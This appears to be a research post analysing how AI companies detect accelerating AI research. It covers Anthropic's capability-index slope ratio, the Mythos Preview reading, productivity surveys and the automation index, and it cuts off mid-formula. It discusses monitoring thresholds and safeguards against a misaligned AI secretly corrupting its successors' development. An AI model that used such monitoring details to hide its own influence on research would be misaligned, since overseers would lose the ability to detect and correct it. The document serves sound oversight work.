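The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI development, for example by doubling the 2020 to 2024 rates. A further level covers AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. At both levels, the framework calls for stronger security against theft of the model.

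Forethought gives the most explicit reasons for its thresholds. It sets the limit at a threefold acceleration because that would probably require AI able to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks. A company could then make an advance like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a single year with the same computing power, and might soon be moving even faster. Forethought sets a warning at a twofold acceleration to leave time to react, so it wants companies to measure their software progress every two months.

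A company that observes the warning should pause unless it already has protections in place. These include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, safeguards against a misaligned AI secretly corrupting the development of its successors, and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions. Forethought also proposes a speed limit on a company's progress, with an exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival.

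| Policy | Acceleration | Baseline | Duration | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 2×, caused by AI | No fixed year | "Sustained" | Soft commitments |
| OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | 5× | 2024 | Several months | Halt until safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | 2×, as an example | 2020–24 | None given | Stronger security |
| Forethought, warning | 2×, plausibly caused by AI | 2020–23 | 18 months, or 6 if AI is very likely the cause | Pause unless protected |
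| Forethought, limit | 3× | 2020–23 | None given | Only with protective measures |

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiple. In Epoch AI's bent-line fit, the public index's growth rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. Five times the pace of 2024 could therefore mean anything from about 42 to 78 points a year, depending on which part of the year is used as the baseline.

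The policies also use different measures. Forethought's multiple applies to software progress, so it excludes gains from buying more chips. A capability index includes those gains, so it can show an acceleration that would not count under Forethought's rule.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic used to rely partly on a set of automated research tasks, because a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up research substantially. Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on nearly all of the tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that ability. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also introduced a slope ratio based on the detection rule that Ho and colleagues had tested on simulated data.

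The ratio uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic combines Epoch AI's public scores with its own results and fits a single index to the combined data. The April version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so the link between them is weak. AECI and ECI scores are not comparable because of this weak link and the private benchmarks.

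Anthropic scores each model at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, and keeps the highest score. It then drops every Claude model that didn't advance the company's own frontier and calculates the slope ratio from the remaining points. In April it used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as a breakpoint and reported all three results. That is better practice than choosing one breakpoint after seeing the results, but Anthropic's card doesn't specify a ratio at which the company would raise an alarm.

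Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if overall capability isn't speeding up, AI can't be speeding it up, and that if capability is speeding up, the company has to investigate why. This reasoning fails if research problems get harder and AI compensates, because the overall pace then stays the same and the ratio stays at 1. By September, Anthropic believed that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

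### Why one model gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3

With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope in the April card rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Both fits use the same scores, and almost all of the difference comes from where the second line starts.

A simplified calculation gives a similar result. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a single line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, gaining 5.8 points takes 5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

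Suppose Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on the old line, and that the new line must start where the old one ends.

- **Breakpoint at Opus 4.6.** Only Mythos Preview comes after it, 61 days later. The new line has to gain the extra 5.8 points in 0.167 years, which is 35 points a year on top of the old 13.6. The ratio is 3.6.
- **Breakpoint at Opus 4.5.** Two models come after it. Opus 4.6, 73 days later, is on the old trend, and Mythos Preview, 134 days later, is 5.8 points above it. The best-fitting line passes between them and adds 12 points a year. The ratio is 1.9.

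Anthropic's own figures differ somewhat, because real models don't fall exactly on the line and the fit adjusts both slopes together. But the example shows that a single jump is enough to produce the whole range.

If only one model comes after the breakpoint, the ratio follows a simple formula:

ratio = 1 + J/L,

where J is the model's lead over the old trend, in months of normal progress, and L is the number of months since the breakpoint. With J = 5.1, the ratio is 3.6 when L is two months and would be 6.1 if L were one. Right after a jump, the ratio therefore depends heavily on how recently the previous model came out, which has little to do with the pace of research.

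The ratio also depends on how the analyst dates the models. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview were dated from that day and Opus 4.6 from its release, the ratio would be about 11. This six-week change in one date would have tripled the result, although the comparison would be unfair because staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too.

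The new model's score was also uncertain. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to give Mythos Preview a precise score. In June, Anthropic scored it at 158.91, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84. Applying that uncertainty to the 5.8-point lead gives a range of about 3 to nearly 10 points, and the ratio with a breakpoint at Opus 4.6 then ranges from 2.4 to 5.3.

Even this interval is probably too narrow. Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, such samples vary only about half as much as new sets of benchmarks would. The AECI is more complicated than an average, so this is only a rough guide. If the interval were twice as wide, its lower end would still be slightly above the old trend, so the jump is better established than any of the ratios calculated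 from it.

Anthropic also checked whether the ratio stayed stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. In a second check, it repeated the calculation at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have looked like a break. This second check can show how often the monitor would have raised a false alarm, but the card gives no false-alarm rate. Anthropic concluded that the trend bent upward, by an amount that varied significantly with the data and the method.

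### The same jump measured over longer periods

A minimum duration makes a threshold less sensitive to jumps. The next table applies the formula to periods of different lengths, all ending with Mythos Preview, and assumes that progress was on the old trend at the start of each.

| Length of period | Progress made, in months at the old pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 11.1 | 1.9 |
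| 12 months | 17.1 | 1.4 |
| 18 months | 23.1 | 1.3 |

If two years of progress in one means a full year at twice the normal pace, the jump was far too small. It put Mythos Preview five months ahead of the trend, and the threshold would require twelve. Forethought's 18-month rule requires 36 months' worth of progress, and the table shows 23. Its six-month rule requires 12 months' worth, and the jump fell only about one AECI point short. The comparison with Forethought's rules is loose because Forethought counts only software progress, uses an older baseline, and applies the six-month rule only when AI is very likely the cause.

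Measuring progress over a long period delays the detection of a change in pace. If the pace had doubled on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, each later month would have added one extra month's worth of progress. With the jump included, the total for the preceding twelve months would have reached two years' worth in early November 2026, seven months after the change. Without the jump, it would have taken until April 2027.

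In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Besides the ratio, the company relied on its judgments that human research had produced the gains and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It also said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

### The readings from April to September

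The first new reading, from Opus 4.7, showed no acceleration. The model was 1.0 point above the old trend, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considered within the normal error. It also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it was not a frontier model and did not affect the slope ratio. Claude Opus 4.8 was on the old trend too, and Anthropic left it out of the ratio for the same reason.

This rule makes sense for measuring the limit of what the company can build. It also means that a monitor can ignore several releases in a row that show no acceleration. In any case, Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show how much that model sped up later research.

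The next frontier model was Claude Mythos 5 in June, followed by Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic recalculated all the scores together for each system card, so the table shows each model's original score and its score in the September card, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | First published score | Score in September |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 (157.32–165.39) | 159.46 (156.30–165.46) |
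| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.73 (157.35–167.11) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) |

Mythos 5 was the first real test of whether April had been a one-time jump. If it had been, the frontier should have continued from Mythos Preview's score of 158.9 at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. Nine weeks at that pace would have brought it to 161.3, almost exactly what Mythos 5 scored. Twice the old pace would have given 163.6, and 4.3 times the old pace 169.

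Anthropic argued that if each better model had been helping to improve the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. Instead it was about as far above it, and Anthropic concluded that the result was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

That conclusion was too strong for one measurement. The interval for Mythos 5 reached 165.4, so it included the 163.6 expected if the pace had doubled, but not the 169 implied by the highest ratio from April. A feedback loop might also take longer than nine weeks to show up in a finished model, particularly if much of the work on Mythos 5 was done before staff had used Mythos Preview for long.

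Anthropic was more cautious in July. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, and the company saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". Opus 5's score of 162.1 was nominally the highest so far, but it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's, so Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and left the slope ratio unchanged.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have applied a consistent rule here. The scores of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were also close, with largely overlapping intervals, yet Mythos 5 counted as a frontier model. In September Anthropic called Opus 5 its previous frontier. The effect on the ratio may have been small this time, but with so few data points, the rule for what counts as a record needs to be set in advance.

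An analyst who could see only the Opus models would have had the alarm in July rather than April. The June and July scores, combined with the leads over the trend, imply a score of roughly 154.4 for Opus 4.7. Opus 5 scored nearly 8 points higher fourteen weeks later, a pace of about 28 points a year, or twice the old pace. Since Opus 4.8 was still on the old trend, most of the gain seems to have come with Opus 5. The improvements behind Mythos Preview may simply have reached the Opus models three months later.

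### A one-time event?

Anthropic gave its clearest assessment in September, when it reported that Mythos 5.1 was above the historical trend by about as much as the other recent Mythos models, and that its gain over earlier models matched the pace before Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the evidence suggested the jump had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

Comparing scores from different editions would have exaggerated the apparent slowdown. Mythos Preview scored 158.91 in the June edition and Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in the September edition, a gain of 3.1 points in 21 weeks. That would suggest a rate of under 8 points a year, little more than half the old pace. But the September edition lowered the scores of Mythos 5 by 1.8 points and Opus 5 by 1.4, changes Anthropic describes as well within the error bars. If Mythos Preview's score also fell by 1.8 points,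 to about 157.1, the gain was 4.9 points, or about 12 a year.

The CUSUM method described earlier, which keeps a running total of gains above the expected amount, provides a second check. An index that normally rises by 13.6 points a year gains 3.4 a quarter. A monitor meant to detect a doubling adds an allowance k of 1.7, so each model's gain is compared with 5.1 points for every quarter since the previous record. The second row shows how the total would have changed on average if the pace had doubled after Mythos Preview.

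| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the scores | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Total if the pace had doubled | 4.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

With the alert level of 4 used earlier, this monitor would have raised an alert in April. The total then fell with each new frontier model, as expected after a level shift. The error in the AECI is probably larger than in the example used to set that alert level, so a single alert would be less reliable here.

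A jump can take much longer to identify from a slope ratio. If an analyst keeps the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 and requires the two lines to meet there, the three Mythos models, all 5 to 6 points above the old trend, produce a ratio of about 1.9 in September. If the analyst instead lets the line jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards is 12 points a year and the ratio is about 0.9. The same scores therefore show either a near doubling of the pace or no acceleration, depending on whether the fit allows a jump. A monitor that reports only the ratio from the joined lines will keep signalling an acceleration for months after a jump.

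Yet three models are too few to show that the pace stayed the same. The September intervals imply a typical error of about 2.3 points per score. If the errors were independent, the slope of 12 points a year would have a standard error of about 8. A doubled pace of 27 points a year would be just under two standard errors above that slope, and a 1.5-fold acceleration, to 20 points a year, would be only one. The models share many benchmarks, which probably makes the differences between their scores more precise than this, but the published intervals are probably too narrow.

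The latest interval is another reason for caution, because it extends 3.8 points below Mythos 5.1's score but 7.0 points above it. This could happen if too few benchmarks are hard enough to tell a very strong model from an even stronger one, the problem Anthropic had reported in April. In that case, the data would be better evidence that Mythos 5.1 had not fallen behind the trend than that it had not moved further ahead.

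### Outside checks and private evidence

Before Mythos 5 was released, METR tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. According to the excerpt Anthropic published, the model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR could not use these tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It considered the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this assessment.

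This gives Anthropic's interpretation some support, but a test without an upper limit is a poor way to detect unusually fast progress. METR's comparison also started from an early version of Mythos Preview, so its baseline already included the April jump.

For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests gave mixed results. The model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a task about training a small language model quickly. METR called this consistent with an above-trend increase in specific research skills, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on tasks that required more judgement and open-ended reasoning.

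These two results can both be true because the index averages over many skills. A model can be on trend overall while improving unusually fast at the narrower skills that speed up AI research. METR also stressed that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* accepts that the model is on the trend of the Mythos models and that it probably doesn't meet Anthropic's very demanding definition of automated research. But it criticizes the process, because decisions have come to depend largely on informal impressions as models have passed one formal test after another. It calls this acceptable if the people involved are looking for the truth, but dangerous if they are looking for a reason to go ahead. It says Anthropic has so far acted responsibly, but doubts that most other companies would, and concludes that the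 process can't be the basis for robust regulation.

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully reproduce the AECI. Anthropic points out that the method works with public scores, but most of the benchmarks it uses are internal, and it describes its choice of which ones to include as the greatest uncertainty in the result. The system cards include scores and intervals for the newest models but not the benchmark results behind them, so an outsider can't remove a questionable benchmark and refit the index. Anthropic's other measures of research speed are mostly private too, and the company admits that they lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

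The published trend may also leave out the strongest models. In a note on another test, Anthropic mentions two models from its August risk report that it does not plan to release. Because the September card calls Opus 5 the previous frontier, the comparison evidently left out any unreleased model that scored higher. Such a trend could stay steady while progress inside the company accelerated.

Later estimates suggest that this may have happened. The figures of 1.5 and 1.7 that thezvi reported after Opus 5.5 was released don't by themselves contradict the September verdict, since a fit that doesn't allow for a jump would give 1.9 for a pure level shift. METR's November estimate of 1.9 is harder to dismiss because it included unreleased models.

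Anthropic's redactions make that estimate hard for the public to check, but they hid less from METR. An estimate by an outside group with access to the unreleased models deserves more weight than a trend fitted only to released models.

### How to classify the April reading

The April reading was almost certainly more than a lucky score for one model, because Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all stayed about 5 points above the old trend. A shared error, such as an internal benchmark that favours the newer models, could still explain part of the gap, and only Anthropic has the data to test this thoroughly.

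Judging by the models released up to September, the jump in capability was real, but the alert was a false alarm about the pace of progress, and the ratio of 4.3 was clearly wrong as a forecast. Anthropic was right to treat the reading as a reason to investigate, which takes little effort, and to wait for more models before drawing a conclusion about the slope.

If METR's November estimate is correct, the pace did rise, by a factor nearer the bottom of the April range than the top. The April alert could then have been early and correct, or it could have been false and a real acceleration happened to follow it. Evidence from released models can't show which. In either case, the September conclusion that April reflected a one-time event would have been wrong, because the pace had reached a turning point.

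It is therefore still unclear whether the April reading shows a real acceleration, though the evidence from unreleased models points towards one. If Anthropic's frontier advances every two and a half months and the scores have the same errors as before, more readings will reduce the standard error of the slope since Mythos Preview from about 8 points a year to 2.6 by late April 2027. That would be small enough to distinguish even a 1.5-fold acceleration from the old pace, provided that Anthropic publishes the scores of its unreleased models, dates all models by the same event, and allows for a jump in the fit.

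## Finding the cause of an acceleration and looking for earlier signs

An alert shows only that capability scores have started to rise faster. If AI systems doing AI research are the cause, progress may keep accelerating as the models improve. If the cause is one very large training run, a company can repeat the gain only by spending more. The company therefore needs to look for the cause before it chooses an expensive response. Ideally, it would notice that its research had sped up before the scores started rising faster.

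### Separating the possible causes

Capability rises because companies use more computing power for training or because they find better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency triples, the same result takes a third of the compute. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, then

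ECI gain in a year = 6.5 × (ln a + ln c),

where a and c are the factors by which algorithmic efficiency and training compute grow in that year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency grows about threefold a year and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With a = 3 and c = 4.5, algorithms contribute 7.1 points and compute 9.8. The total of 17 is somewhat above the measured pace of about 14, which is reasonable for such rough inputs.

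Under the formula, doubling the pace by adding 14 points a year would require annual growth to rise by a further factor of e^(14/6.5), or 8.6. Training compute would have to grow 39-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, or algorithmic efficiency 26-fold instead of threefold. An analyst who knew that training compute was still growing at its usual rate could therefore rule it out as the cause. Outsiders usually can't do this, because companies have published little about the training compute of models since 2024. There is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements work best in large training runs, which makes the contributions of compute and algorithms harder to separate.

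If better algorithms caused the acceleration, the next step is to find out whether the company put more into research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by their shares of spending. For example, if staff account for a third of spending and triple in a year, and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, research effort grows about 3.2-fold. If it was already growing at that rate before the alert, more money and people can't explain the acceleration, which leaves a new training method or research done by AI.

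| Cause | Evidence for it | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | Training compute above its trend, a more expensive model | A return to the old pace unless spending keeps up |
| More staff or experiments | Faster growth in research spending after adjusting for prices | A return to the old pace once spending growth slows |
| A new training method | Gains that start with the method and spread as other companies adopt it | A jump, or a few years of faster growth |
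| Research done by AI | More progress from the same staff and chips, and less when staff lose access to the newest models | Further acceleration, unless something else holds research back |

The cause of an acceleration can be hard to find, as it was with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that triggered the April 2026 alert. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for its score. The score might be a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, the training run might have been unusually large, the model might have learned general skills that will keep speeding up progress on long tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two most plausible. He noted that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. If a point on Anthropic's internal index is worth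 about the same as an ECI point, 2.4 times the normal training compute would be enough to explain the model's 5.8-point lead over the old trend.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had given no significant help. The company calls these interviews its most direct evidence but the hardest for it to support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. Interviews are good at tracing a particular idea to a person, but they could miss many small time savings that let the same people test more ideas.

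Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concentrated on positive claims, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

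### Why steady progress doesn't rule out an AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic argues that a steady pace rules out an AI-driven acceleration. This is true only if the pace would have stayed the same without AI help. In the invented example below, research gets harder for two years while AI gets more helpful. The pace is measured in index points per year.

| Year | Pace without AI help | AI multiplies the pace by | Measured pace | Measured pace relative to year 0 |
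|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1.0 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.0 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.8 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.0 | 28 | 2.0 |

By year 2, AI accounts for half of all progress, but the measured pace hasn't changed. When research stops getting harder, the pace doubles within two years, even though AI's contribution grows no faster than before.

Something close to this exact cancellation is normal in technology. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort, because new ideas become harder to find. AI companies have kept up partly by hiring, with total staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year. A company with 2,000 researchers that tripled that number every year would have 54,000 after three years. Hiring has to slow at some point, and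 AI could then make up the difference without visibly changing the trend.

Anthropic described this situation in September when it said that recent models had been key to maintaining its pace. If that is correct, the pace would have fallen without those models. Whether such a case crosses the company's threshold depends on what the pace is compared with. By year 2 of the example, the pace is twice what it would be without AI help but the same as the historical pace.

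*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. It compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with how fast further progress gets harder. When the feedback is stronger, small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next. This growth can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without it. A steady index is therefore only weak evidence that no feedback loop has begun, though it is good evidence that the time left to prepare hasn't yet shrunk.

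To rule out a feedback loop, a company would have to estimate how fast it would progress without AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, possibly using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

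### Why capability scores warn late

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the model's scores. During that time the model could speed up research inside the company without any sign of it in the public index. The April score couldn't show this effect either, because any AI help in building Mythos Preview had come from earlier models.

Suppose the pace of research doubles on 1 January, companies release models two months after finishing them, and a monitor needs six months of scores to detect the change. The alert comes at the start of September, after eight months in which research has progressed as much as it would have in 16 months at the old pace. Scores from unreleased models would bring the alert forward by two months, but the monitor would still need six months of scores.

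Anthropic cited this lag as a reason not to treat the April jump as a sign that Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold, since any AI-driven speed-up would have come from earlier models. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this reasoning backward because, if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one.

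### Asking staff how much faster they work

Surveys can estimate productivity gains as soon as staff start using a new model. According to Todd, Anthropic researchers' median estimate in February was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the average estimate in Anthropic's system card was about four times their productivity without AI help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the same result from a March poll that asked 130 people in the company's research teams how much more they produced on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

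People are poor judges of how much AI increases their productivity. Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. He also suspects that the people who use AI most are more likely to answer surveys about it. An upward trend in the answers could still be informative if the bias stays the same, but a new model that impresses its users might increase both their productivity and their tendency to exaggerate it.

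Redwood Research adds that "four times as productive" has several possible meanings. It could mean that AI help is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that the help is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because extra people can't all work on the same step. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. That figure can be high because staff use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an Anthropic engineer estimated would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent four years on them without AI.

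Redwood Research uses the first meaning and guesses, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55. It criticises Anthropic for publishing the result without giving the exact question or saying clearly how far the company believed the result. A careful survey by an outside group would cost little compared with most ways of measuring AI research.

### Converting faster work into faster progress

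Even an accurate productivity figure doesn't equal the acceleration in AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research estimates the speed of algorithmic research as

speed = s^0.55 × c^0.45,

where s is how many times faster staff work and c is the increase in computing power for experiments. If staff work four times faster with the same computing power, research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which don't speed up. The overall acceleration factor is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75.

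The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table gives the resulting acceleration factors.

| Staff work faster by | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2 times | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 4 times | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 8 times | 1.58 | 2.43 | 3.19 |

Using Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, progress speeds up by less than 25% for any of these exponents, and a change that small would take years to detect from capability scores. Using Anthropic's figure of four, the speedup ranges from modest to just above the company's threshold of two, depending on the exponent.

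Anthropic also estimates that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up AI progress by less than a factor of two. But it estimates that a twofold acceleration would take roughly ten times the reported gain, or about 40 times faster work, while Redwood Research's formula requires only 5.3 times. The formula would match Anthropic's estimate if its exponent were about 0.25, which would make research depend far more on computing power than on people. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic may be relying on an unpublished model of AI progress that gives more reassuring results, and asks the company to publish it or have outsiders review it.

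The acceleration also depends on the share of progress due to algorithms. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that share is about 42% of the ECI's growth instead of two thirds, and a fourfold productivity gain produces an acceleration of 1.5 instead of 1.75.

The formula gives the pace immediately after work speeds up and doesn't account for research getting harder. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a one-time increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by the same factor, and growth then returns to its old rate. A 2.15-fold increase would add 6.5 × ln 2.15, or 5 ECI points, which is about four months of normal progress. A real but one-time fourfold gain in productivity would therefore eventually look like a level shift. The pace stays higher only if AI keeps making researchers more productive.

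### METR's objections to Anthropic's reasoning

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from productivity surveys. It also thought Anthropic's overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. For example, a model might speed up the whole company even if it can't replace a senior researcher.

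In the Mythos Preview system card in April, Anthropic said it considers a dramatic acceleration unlikely unless AI can replace at least many senior researchers or has extreme skill in a few areas central to AI research. It expects staff would notice either. This is plausible for a sudden change but less convincing for a gradual one, in which each model saves a little more time across many kinds of work.

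METR's November estimate strengthens the objection, because Anthropic hadn't reported full automation of its research by then. If METR is right, the company nearly doubled its pace with the help of partial automation.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. People were involved in every area measured. Anthropic plans to publish new readings regularly.

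According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The index will be too high if Claude rates its own work too generously, or if newer versions rate more generously than older ones. The July tasks may also include work that staff took on only because Claude could do it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, which would let them check the ratings.

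The jump from 1% to 26% could also have happened without automation accelerating. A share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve, as a benchmark score does, so it can rise suddenly when many tasks are close to the cutoff. On the logistic curve, steady improvement that takes the share from 1% to 26% in six months would take it to 92% in the next six.

The index also doesn't translate directly into faster research. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the next 64% of the work also took half as long, they would work about 2.4 times as fast. The tasks that AI takes over first may also be the easiest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples, and starts from the widespread view that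 such agents still pick only the low-hanging fruit.

Figures on computer code have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. If writing code used to take 40% of an engineer's time and is now eight times as fast, the engineer's work overall is only about 1.5 times as fast (1/(0.6 + 0.05)). Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

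Research judgement may be a more useful early sign, because it is one of the main things AI still lacks. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had its models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human choice could be improved. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the same Claude model favoured the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

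CoBench, Anthropic's internal fault-finding test, measures practical skill on the company's own systems. Anthropic can run it before releasing a model, so a result can come earlier than a public score. However, every problem in the test has a known answer, and the model doesn't have to decide which problems are worth studying. A model could therefore reach the 85% that Anthropic associates with replacing its researchers and still lack their judgement.

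Another approach compares the cost of making the same progress with AI and with people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then tested six AI models, with a budget of up to $10,000 each, on improving an already highly optimised version. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, but AI agents have so far made only small contributions. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and a contest with a clear score is easier to automate than most research. Still, the measure has a natural alert level, the point at which progress becomes cheaper with AI than with people.

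### Revenue and the price of computing power

Todd also watches revenue, because it depends on what customers pay and companies can't easily train a model to raise it. He estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

Much of this acceleration could come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company has $90 of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has $10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. An analyst should look at each company separately. Even then, a rise in revenue shows that customers find AI more useful or that a company has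 raised its prices, and is only weak evidence of how fast research is moving.

The rental price of AI chips could give an earlier warning. If AI can do valuable research, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run it. Todd reports that computing prices had usually fallen about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. At the usual rate they would have fallen 11%, so they ended up about 46% above trend. He couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or a temporary result of demand for Anthropic's coding products. A shortage of chips would also raise the price. The signal would be clearer if companies published how much computing power their own AI researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the level of this spending, though OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold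 in six months.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

r × e × 6.5 > 1,

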